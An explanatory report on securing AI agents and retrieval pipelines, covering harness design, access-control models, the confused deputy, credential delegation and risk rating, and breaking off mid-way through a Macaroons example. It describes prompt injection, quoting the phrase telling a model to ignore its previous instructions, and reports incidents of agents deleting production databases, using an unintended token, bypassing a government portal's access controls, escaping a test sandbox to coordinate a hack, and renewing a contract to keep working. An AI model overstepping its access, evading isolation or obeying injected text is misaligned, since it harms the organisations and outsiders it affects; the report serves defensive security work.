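# Securing AI agents: permissions, access control and the audit of retrieval-augmented generation

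## How AI agents, retrieval pipelines and access control work

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal, choosing and carrying out its own steps. A chatbot asked about a supplier's invoice can only produce text, while an agent can open the mailbox, look up the order and prepare the payment. To do this, the agent needs access to the company's email, documents and business systems. If the model makes a mistake or someone manipulates it, the agent can do whatever that access allows.

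Securing agents is therefore largely a matter of access control, which governs who may do what to which resource. Governments have begun to treat agent security as a separate problem. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance covers risks such as privilege escalation, where an actor gains more access than intended, and gaps in accountability.

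### The accounts agent

A hypothetical firm of 400 people has an accounts agent that works for a clerk in the finance team. The agent has three tools. One reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, one searches an index of 50,000 internal documents, and one prepares payments of up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day in total. The clerk has permission to open 5,000 of the documents. The other 45,000 include salary records and board papers.

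### From a goal to an action

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user by repeatedly calling tools in a loop. Suppose the clerk types a request to pay this morning's invoice from the stationery supplier if it matches the order. The model cannot do this alone, because a language model only takes in and produces text. The harness, the software between the model and the firm's systems, supplies the model with instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the accounts agent would work in much the same way.

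The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. It contains standing instructions, a definition of each tool (its name, description and parameters) and the clerk's message. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. In Bolin's example, the call contains the name of a command-line tool, a command that prints a file, the folder to run it in and an identifier that links the result to the request.

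The accounts agent would probably call the mailbox tool first, with the supplier's name as an argument. The harness runs the search, appends the email to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model might then call the document search to find the purchase order, and after that the payment tool, with an amount, an account number and a reference. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

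A call can't affect the mailbox or the payment system until the harness runs it, so the harness is a natural place to check it. How well the harness can do this depends on the design of the tool. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a general command-line tool gives the harness only a string of text, in the same form for every action, while a dedicated tool has typed arguments that the harness can intercept, block or log. If the payment tool has a field for the amount, one line of ordinary code can compare that field with £5,000, but if the payment is inside a free-form command, other software has to interpret the command first.

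Everything the agent reads stays in the prompt for later steps, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation to save space. An email that the agent reads at step two can therefore still affect a tool call at step nine.

Some tools come with the harness and others from outside it. Outside tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). If a firm puts an MCP server in front of its document store, any agent that supports the standard can connect to it. Anthropic reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that developers download the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month. The July 2026 version brought authorization under the standard into line with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols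 that corporate login systems already use. Tools connected through MCP may still not get the same protection as the harness's own tools. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, an area with limited file and network access, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### From a document to an answer

The accounts agent's document search is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a document store for relevant passages and giving them to a model to answer from. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Lewis and colleagues and explains that it supplies information missing from the model's training data, such as events after training or a firm's private files.

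The UK government's *AI Insights* (2025) describes a workflow that starts with ingestion. Software extracts the text from a document, such as a PDF of a supplier contract, or transcribes a recorded meeting. It then cuts the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The chunks and embeddings go into a vector index, the database that the agent searches by comparing these lists. All of this happens before anyone asks a question, and a firm that later changes how it cuts or embeds text has to re-index every chunk.

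The model calls the search tool to find the payment terms for this supplier. The embedding model turns the query into a list of numbers as well, and the retriever scores chunks by how closely their lists match it. A common score is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. With lists of two numbers, a query at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The retriever keeps the k best-scoring chunks, where the developers choose k, and another model may re-rank them. The best chunks go into the prompt with the query, and the model writes its answer from them.

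That score does not depend on who is searching. A search about pay ranks a confidential salary review by the same measure as the clerk's own invoices, so the firm has to apply document permissions as a separate step. The index also needs protection. Ammann and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct the original text from embeddings with "alarmingly high accuracy", and they conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the documents.

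### Who may do what

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization decides what that actor may do. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, warns developers in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* not to confuse the two, because a user who has logged in correctly is often not entitled to perform every action the system makes possible. Security engineers use the word "principal" for a person, agent or service to which they can give permissions and attribute actions, so the clerk is a principal and the accounts agent can be one too.

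Least privilege means giving a principal only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In OWASP's example, an accountant and a sales representative may have the same rank, but the accountant should probably not have access to the customer database, and the sales representative should not see payroll. The principle depends on software that denies any request unless a rule allows it, and that checks every request against the specific item requested. OWASP describes a bank web page whose address ends in an account number. If a customer can change 901 to 523 and read a stranger's transactions, the bank has checked that the customer may view accounts, but not which ones.

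Engineers usually define permissions by role, attribute or relationship. In role-based access control (RBAC), permissions belong to a role, and people get them by holding that role. The firm would create an accounts clerk role that can read invoices and prepare payments, and assign it to the clerk. RBAC is simple to set up but handles exceptions poorly, because rules can depend only on the role. A clerk who may see one region's contracts needs a new role for that region, and as roles multiply, which OWASP calls "role explosion", they become harder to test and audit.

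Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define attribute-based access control (ABAC) as a method in which the system decides on a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. The firm's payment limit can be written as such a policy, which allows the accounts agent to prepare a payment if it is no more than £5,000 and brings the day's total to no more than £20,000.

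Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) decides access from the relationships between principals and objects. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues describe Google's permission system in *Zanzibar* (2019). It stores statements of the form "user U has relation R to object O". A group can take the place of the user, and a rule can give a folder's viewers access to the documents inside it. If a clerk belongs to the finance group, and the finance group can view the contracts folder, then the clerk can view a contract in that folder without being listed on it individually. Such statements make up an access control list (ACL), the record of which users and groups may open a document. Zanzibar held more than two trillion of these lists and answered over 95% of checks within ten milliseconds. This speed matters for search because, as Pang and colleagues note, serving one set of results often takes tens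 to hundreds of checks.

OWASP recommends attribute-based and relationship-based access control over role-based access control for most application development. A firm can also combine them, since a role can be one of the attributes. For the invented firm, relationships would suit access to the 50,000 documents, and attributes would suit the payment limits.

### The confused deputy

A system can apply its permission rules exactly as written and still allow an action they were meant to prevent. The standard example is in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there had given a compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output,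 and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

That access came from the compiler's licence, which nobody had meant for users' debugging output. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and could not keep them apart. Security engineers still use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate access. Tymshare first let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability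 for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not choose it as the output file.

The accounts agent is in the same position as the compiler. If the firm lets it search all 50,000 documents under its own account, the clerk can ask an innocent question and get an answer drawn from a board paper, even though every check passed. According to TechInformed, the joint guidance of May 2026 also describes a confused deputy scenario and warns that agents with excessive privileges can amplify a single compromise.

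Someone outside the firm can exploit the same weakness without an account on any of its systems. They can use prompt injection, which means putting text in material the model reads to make it follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The obvious way to reach the accounts agent is through supplier email.

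### Why agents strain these controls

Traditional access control relies on somebody knowing in advance what a program is for. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app's developer selects a fixed set of permissions, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to judge whether each one is necessary. An agent's permissions have to be worked out from a sentence of ordinary language. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. Least privilege here means access to only that issue and its comment box within GitLab, but nobody could have written that rule before the request arrived. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and the prompt now contains outside text that could distort any attempt to work them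 out. Clearing the prompt would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned so far.

The agent also chooses how to reach its goal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that different paths to the same goal can touch different resources, and that permission for one path may not cover another. The accounts agent might check an invoice against the purchase order, the contract or last year's invoices, and may have to open the email before it can determine which it needs. The clerk therefore has to delegate enough authority for the agent to make that choice after opening the email, while still limiting what it can do next.

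Another difficulty is that language models receive instructions and data in the same text. Database programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Harnesses label parts of the prompt by role, but Bolin describes a role as indicating how much weight the content should have, which does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because engineers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does, whereas they could repair Hardy's compiler.

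A firm also cannot simply stop its agents from acting on what they read. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent summarising a GitLab issue may reasonably find that the issue depends on another and summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Zhou and Zhang draw a related distinction between information that may influence a decision and information that grants authority. For example, the accounts agent can properly use a supplier's email to learn how much the supplier is asking for, but it should not treat the email as approval to send the money to a new bank account.

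Permission for one step does not imply permission for the next. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It needs authorization to read the records, and separate authorization to send them to an outside processing service, to share the draft with a reviewing agent, which is another principal, and to deliver the report outside the organisation. Likewise, the accounts agent may be allowed to read supplier email and prepare payments, but that does not authorize it to pay whatever account number an email contains. If the firm uses a model on another company's servers, every chunk in the prompt is also sent outside the firm.

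Permissions can also become outdated during a task. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message can still be waiting in a queue after someone has withdrawn approval for it, and that a stored result can remain after the access used to produce it has ended. If the clerk loses access to a contract at noon, the agent's prompt may still contain the passage the agent retrieved at eleven.

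## Listing an organisation's agents and rating the harm each could do

A firm can't set permissions for an agent it doesn't know about, so it has to start by listing its agents. The checklist in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, begins with an inventory of every pilot and production agent. The next item is to rank those agents by the harm each could do.

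### Finding the agents

No single system lists every agent, because agents get their access in several ways. The identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, is a good place to start. Its administrators can export every registered application and service account (an account for software instead of a person) with its permissions. If an unfamiliar application can read mailboxes or files, someone should ask who approved it.

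Many agents use API keys, which are secret strings that programs send to a service to prove they are allowed to use it. A firm's account with a model provider normally shows which keys are active and how much traffic each carries. A key with steady traffic belongs to some program, even if nobody remembers which. The firm should also check the keys to its own systems, such as the payment system. Company card statements may show model subscriptions that employees bought without telling the IT department.

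Email suites, customer databases and code-hosting sites let employees connect outside apps by clicking through a consent screen. An employee who connects a meeting assistant to their calendar may give an agent access to every invitation and attachment in it. These services usually have an administrator's page that lists the connected apps and the permissions each has.

The firm can also find agents by listing the MCP servers that expose its own systems and reading their logs to see which agents connect. OpenAI recommends a registry of approved tools with a gateway in front of them, so that an unknown tool does not become part of the firm's live systems just because an agent can find it.

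Developers' machines are probably the hardest place to search for agents. A coding agent on a laptop can often read the developer's files and use the developer's logins, and it may never appear in a central system. Device-management software can list installed agent programs and collect their configuration files, which name the MCP servers they use. A scanner can also look for keys in ordinary files, since any agent that can read a key can use it, whatever the firm meant the agent to do.

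One agent will usually appear in several of these places. The accounts agent, for example, might appear as an application in the identity provider, a key at the model provider and a client in the document server's logs. Someone has to match these traces and combine them into one entry. Traces that match no known agent, such as a heavily used key with no owner, need investigating first.

### Why some agents stay off the list

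An agent that runs under an employee's own login looks like that employee in most logs. A supplier's update can add an agent to software the firm already uses, without anyone at the firm requesting it. The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) points out that some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task.

Unregistered agents appear to be common. In a survey published by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, 54% of organisations reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

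In their joint guidance, the six agencies recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not registered. An unregistered agent then stops working, which gives its owner a reason to come forward. This does not catch an agent using a borrowed employee login, because the system treats the agent as that employee.

### What to record

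OpenAI's checklist includes an agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The accounts agent's owner could be the finance manager, and its purpose would be to match supplier invoices with orders and prepare payments. Its three tools determine the remaining entries.

Three more fields would help with the rating. The first is the agent's credentials and who issued them. The second is who can supply text that the agent reads, which here includes anyone who knows the supplier mailbox's address. The third is where the harness runs and who operates it, because this affects who is responsible for what. If a provider runs the platform, OpenAI expects the provider to secure the service and protect any credentials it stores. The firm still decides who may use the agent, what data it may access and when it needs approval.

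Entries go out of date even when nobody at the firm changes anything. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, and advises firms to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide gives three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The blast radius is the harm it could still cause even when all enforced controls work. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

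Only enforced controls count towards the last two. OpenAI treats instructions to a model as guidance that can improve its judgment, and relies on independent controls to contain it. If the accounts agent is prompted to keep payments under £5,000 but the payment system accepts any amount, the firm should rate the agent as if it had no limit.

Suppose that, in this invented example, the payment account holds £300,000, payments leave as soon as the agent prepares them, and the finance manager reviews the account every Friday. Without enforced limits, the agent could send the full £300,000 in one payment. With limits of £5,000 per payment and £20,000 a day, it could send £100,000 over the five working days between reviews.

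| Measure | No enforced payment limits | Limits of £5,000 per payment and £20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Supplier mailbox, 50,000 documents, payments of any size to any bank account | The same mailbox, documents and bank accounts, with smaller payments |
| Blast radius | Loss of £300,000, and disclosure of any of the 50,000 documents | Loss of £100,000 by the Friday review, and disclosure of any of the 50,000 documents |
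| Maximum completed effect | One payment of £300,000 | £100,000 in payments, or the disclosure of a board paper if that would cost the firm more |

The daily limit reduces the possible loss the most. With only the limit on each payment, the agent could empty the account in 60 payments. The Friday review also reduces the possible loss, because it limits how many days money can leave before the manager checks the account. If the manager checked every day, the maximum loss between checks would fall to £20,000.

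Financial loss is easier to rate than most other harms. For the others, OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. The joint guidance advises organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

### What a payment cap leaves open

Payment limits don't reduce the harm an agent could do through the documents it can read. A limit compares an amount with a threshold, and a document search has no amount to compare. Once the agent has retrieved a salary review, no later check on a payment can reverse that.

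OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply controls what the agent sends. But the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and the information could still get out by another route that the firm permits.

The accounts agent has no tool for sending email, but it can still disclose what it reads in at least three ways. Its answer to the clerk can quote a board paper, and if an outside company hosts the model, the passage has already left the firm in the prompt. The agent could also write a colleague's salary in the reference field of a £1 payment, which is well within both limits. OpenAI advises firms to review tools in combination because an agent with access to sensitive data can disclose it if it also has a way to send something out.

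A limit on what an agent can read has to apply to its search. Letting the agent search only the documents that the clerk may open cuts the number it can reach by 90%, from 50,000 to 5,000. Those 5,000 still need a limit on where their contents can go.

A cap also doesn't restrict what a payment is for. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but the renewal commits the firm to a contract, which is outside the agent's task. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals, but the agent may infer that renewing is part of the job.

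### Kinds of threat

OpenAI lists eight classes of attack or failure for firms to test: prompt injection, misuse of tools, abuse of identity or delegated authority, compromised components from suppliers, poisoned context or memory, disclosure of sensitive data, runaway execution, and tampering with controls or logs. It specifies what to verify for each class. For prompt injection, the firm should verify that untrusted content cannot authorize a sensitive action.

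OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OpenAI and the six agencies recommend, includes many of the same risks, as well as people's tendency to trust an agent too readily and insecure communication between agents. The agencies sort risks by where they arise: privileges, design and configuration, the agent's behaviour, the connections between agents and tools, and accountability.

Their example of a privilege risk is a confused deputy much like the accounts agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. In their example of a behaviour risk, an insider asks a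 software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.

With the payment limits in place, the accounts agent can lose £100,000 between reviews, whether the cause is an injected instruction, a stolen credential or a misread invoice. The rating can therefore be set without predicting which of these will happen. If the agent can tamper with its own limits, however, they no longer count as enforced, and the figure returns to £300,000.

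### Four incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a code freeze that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent's messages indicated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production (live) database. Replit had not separated the development and production databases, and did so after the incident.

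In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, using access that nobody had intended it to have. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched for another one and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent deleted the database with one request, which took nine seconds.

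PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent a day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered all the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Either way, the token gave far more access than the work needed. A delay on deletion would also have helped. Railway already held deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the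 delay to both.

The PocketOS agent's access covered every file it could read and everything that the credentials in those files could open. An inventory based on intended access would have listed only staging.

The other two incidents affected organisations that had not deployed the agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed the portal's access controls and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a forensic investigation.

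The known harm was limited. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual records. The company did not notify the government until 10 September, nearly three months after the access (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The news reports don't identify the missing limit, but it was probably an enforced restriction on which outside systems the agent could reach and what it could do there, since a research task did not require non-public data.

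The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' maximum hacking ability, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. The missing limit was effective isolation, both from the internet and between the agents, which is the main protection for outsiders when a test is designed to bring out a model's full hacking ability.

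### How common is weak oversight?

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, which dates from October 2026 and covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

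*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey published by Illumio. The company sells software that limits the spread of breaches by restricting connections between systems, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need external limits on agents. About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Similar shares had seen one access data it should not have, or start an action nobody had approved. Yet when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what the agent may do, making it the least chosen option.

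Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders for Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026). Only 23% reported full visibility into the agents in their organisation, and Rubrik's researchers thought even that was probably too high, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. The 23% is far below Illumio's 84%, partly because "full" visibility is a stricter test and a company can monitor the AI systems it knows about without having found all its agents.

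Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 decision-makers for Cequence, which sells agent security. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, including 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss.

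Darktrace, another security vendor, asked security professionals how much autonomy AI has in their security operations. Only 14% said it could take some corrective actions independently, while 70% said it could act with human approval. A company could easily belong to both this 70% and Illumio's 70% if it has stopped reviewing some routine decisions but still requires approval when AI responds to an attack. Illumio's figure therefore does not mean that most companies let agents act freely.

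All four companies sell products for the problems they asked about, and their respondents described their own organisations. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many organisations have agents they can't fully trace. They can't show how often an agent causes harm, because none compares the number of incidents with the number of tasks agents performed.

### How far to deploy

The six agencies' guidance gives two versions of its main advice. The introduction says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The conclusion recommends deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which leaves room for riskier tasks later. The guidance also describes how to increase an agent's independence in stages and advises considering alternatives to agents, including getting rid of low-value processes.

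In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the stricter version. It had learned of an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

OpenAI argues for wider use under enforced limits. Its guide recommends starting with a narrow purpose and adding capabilities as evidence accumulates that the limits work. It warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards less governed tools, some of which would be missing from the inventory. OpenAI sells agents and benefits from wider use, but others make a similar case. Markus Nispel's opinion piece for TechRadar, *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, gives the example of an agent that finds a faulty network policy at 2 a.m., checks that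 its fix is within set limits and applies it. If the agent needed approval, the fault would remain until someone was awake to give it.

Both sides would start small, so they disagree mainly about what evidence a firm needs before going further. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. OpenAI's approach assumes that a firm can test its limits well enough to justify expanding an agent's access.

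The agencies' objection is strongest where safety depends on the model's behaviour, which can change with the wording of a prompt. It is weaker where ordinary software enforces a limit. The invented firm can submit a payment of £5,001 and confirm that the payment system refuses it, and the result holds whichever model sends the request. Wider use is therefore easier to defend where such a limit bounds the harm and the firm can absorb or reverse what remains. Letting agents read sensitive documents is harder to defend, because the firm cannot reverse a disclosure.

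Under the stricter version of the agencies' advice, the firm should not deploy the accounts agent, since it handles money and confidential documents. Under the other version, the firm could begin with an agent that searches only the clerk's 5,000 documents and drafts payments for the clerk to send. The firm could let the agent send small payments itself once tests had shown that the limits work.

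## Giving an agent an identity and limited credentials

Even an agent that only drafts payments needs an account to log in to the firm's systems. The firm can let it use the clerk's login, run it on a service account that other programs share, or give it its own identity and have the clerk delegate some authority to it. The choice affects what the agent can reach, whose name appears in the logs and how easily the firm can revoke the agent's access.

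### Whose login should the agent use?

| Login | What the agent can reach | What the logs show | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own | Everything the clerk can reach | The clerk | Change the clerk's password and end open sessions, which also interrupts the clerk |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account | Replace the account's key, which stops every program that uses it |
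| Its own identity, with delegated authority | The part of the clerk's authority that the task needs | The agent, and the clerk it acted for | Disable the agent, or cancel one task |

Letting the agent use the clerk's login takes the least work. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, describes this as a common pattern and warns against it. Security engineers call it impersonation, because the payment system identifies only the clerk. Finance departments need to prove who made a transaction so that the person can't plausibly deny it later. With a shared login, the logs look the same whether the clerk paid a fraudster or an injected instruction caused the agent to do it.

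*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a shared account. A team in a hurry puts a procurement agent on an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders outside policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to reconstruct events from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

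NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the user or system that operates it. The payment system can then identify both the agent and the clerk. OpenAI adds that one credential can't fully describe an agent. Its guide combines a list of the agent's software components, the identity of the running program, an identifier for the task and often identifiers for the client and session. The task identifier matters because the same program may work for two clerks in one morning, with different permissions each time.

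Delegation limits an agent's access, which a separate identity can't do on its own. If the firm gives the accounts agent its own identity with permanent access to all 50,000 documents, the logs will improve but the confused deputy problem will remain.

### Delegating a task, step by step

Delegation relies on tokens, pieces of data that a program presents to a service instead of a password. Many are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed lists of facts such as who the user is, which service may accept the token and when it expires. For the stationery invoice, the process could run as follows.

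1. The clerk signs in through the firm's identity provider, which confirms to the harness who the clerk is.
2. The agent's program separately proves its own identity to the firm's authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
3. The clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice. The authorization server issues a task token that names the clerk, the agent and the purpose.
4. When the agent needs the payment system, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential that works only there, covers only this kind of action and expires within minutes.
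5. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time and that the token is meant for it. It then checks whether the clerk and the agent may both do what the request asks.

OpenAI's guide recommends this kind of exchange because the firm can refuse or narrow a request before the agent reaches the protected system. The payment system still has to make the final check on each payment, because a valid token shows only that the authorization server approved some access.

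Several standards cover parts of this process. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as a standard for generating, protecting and delivering authorization tokens. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to handle sign-in. OAuth 2.1, still a draft in February 2026, combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. Among other changes, it removes an option that let applications collect a user's password and exchange it for a token.

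Token exchange, an OAuth extension, handles the fourth step. The harness can submit one token for the clerk, as the subject, and another for the agent, as the actor, and the authorization server can issue a new token that names both. If the server is set to leave out the actor, the payment system again receives only the clerk's identity, so the agent impersonates the clerk even though it has its own identity.

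The second step is hard because a program that proves its identity with a stored password needs somewhere safe to keep that password. SPIFFE, a framework for workload identity (the identity of a running program), avoids the need for a stored password. Software that implements SPIFFE, such as SPIRE, inspects the process and the machine it runs on, then issues a short-lived cryptographic identity. The accounts agent's ID might be `spiffe://firm.example/accounts-agent`. This identifies the program but not the clerk it is working for, so the firm also needs OAuth.

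MCP authorization applies OAuth to agents' tools. It specifies how an agent finds a remote tool's authorization server and obtains a token for that tool. The tool's server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass the agent's token to another system. Without these rules, a compromised document server could take the token it received from the accounts agent and try to use it to access the payment system. MCP servers on the user's machine usually get their credentials from local settings files instead, and NIST warns that such files often hold unprotected keys.

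### What coarse scopes leave out

An OAuth token normally describes permissions as scopes, which are short labels such as `payments:write`. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, offer only coarse scopes. The label `payments:write` doesn't specify an amount, payee or invoice number, so a token with that scope would let the accounts agent pay the stationery supplier £840, but also pay £5,000 to an account number from a fraudulent email.

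Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace the label with structured fields. The firm could issue a token for one payment of up to £840, to the bank account on the supplier's record, for one invoice. But the authorization server needs these details when it issues the token, and the agent may find the right invoice only after reading several emails. The firm can therefore start the task with permission to read and issue the payment token once the agent has identified the invoice. It still needs rules that check each payment, because the token can't establish that the invoice is genuine.

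Some systems choose an agent's permissions automatically. Zhou and Zhang describe a design by El Helou and colleagues that selects permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task. This saves someone from writing a rule for every request, but a poor match can give the agent too much access before it starts work.

The original user and purpose can also get lost after the first service. If the payment system calls a fraud checker and then a bank connection, each may receive only the identity of the previous service. Transaction tokens, which are still in development, are meant to carry the missing details along the chain. A participant in a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, said the tokens work mainly inside one trust domain (a set of systems that accept the same issuer of identities). Another participant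 mentioned proposals to extend them across domains.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

Agents often pass work to sub-agents, which may need less access than the main agent has. The main agent can request a narrower token from the authorization server each time or, if it holds an attenuating token, narrow that token itself.

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, are the best-known design. The service that issues a Macaroon keeps a secret key *k*. It combines *k* with the token's identifier using a keyed hash function *H*, which produces a code that nobody can feasibly reverse or forge without the key. This code is the token's first signature:

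*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier)

To add a restriction, called a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "payments up to £5,000")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "stationery supplier only")

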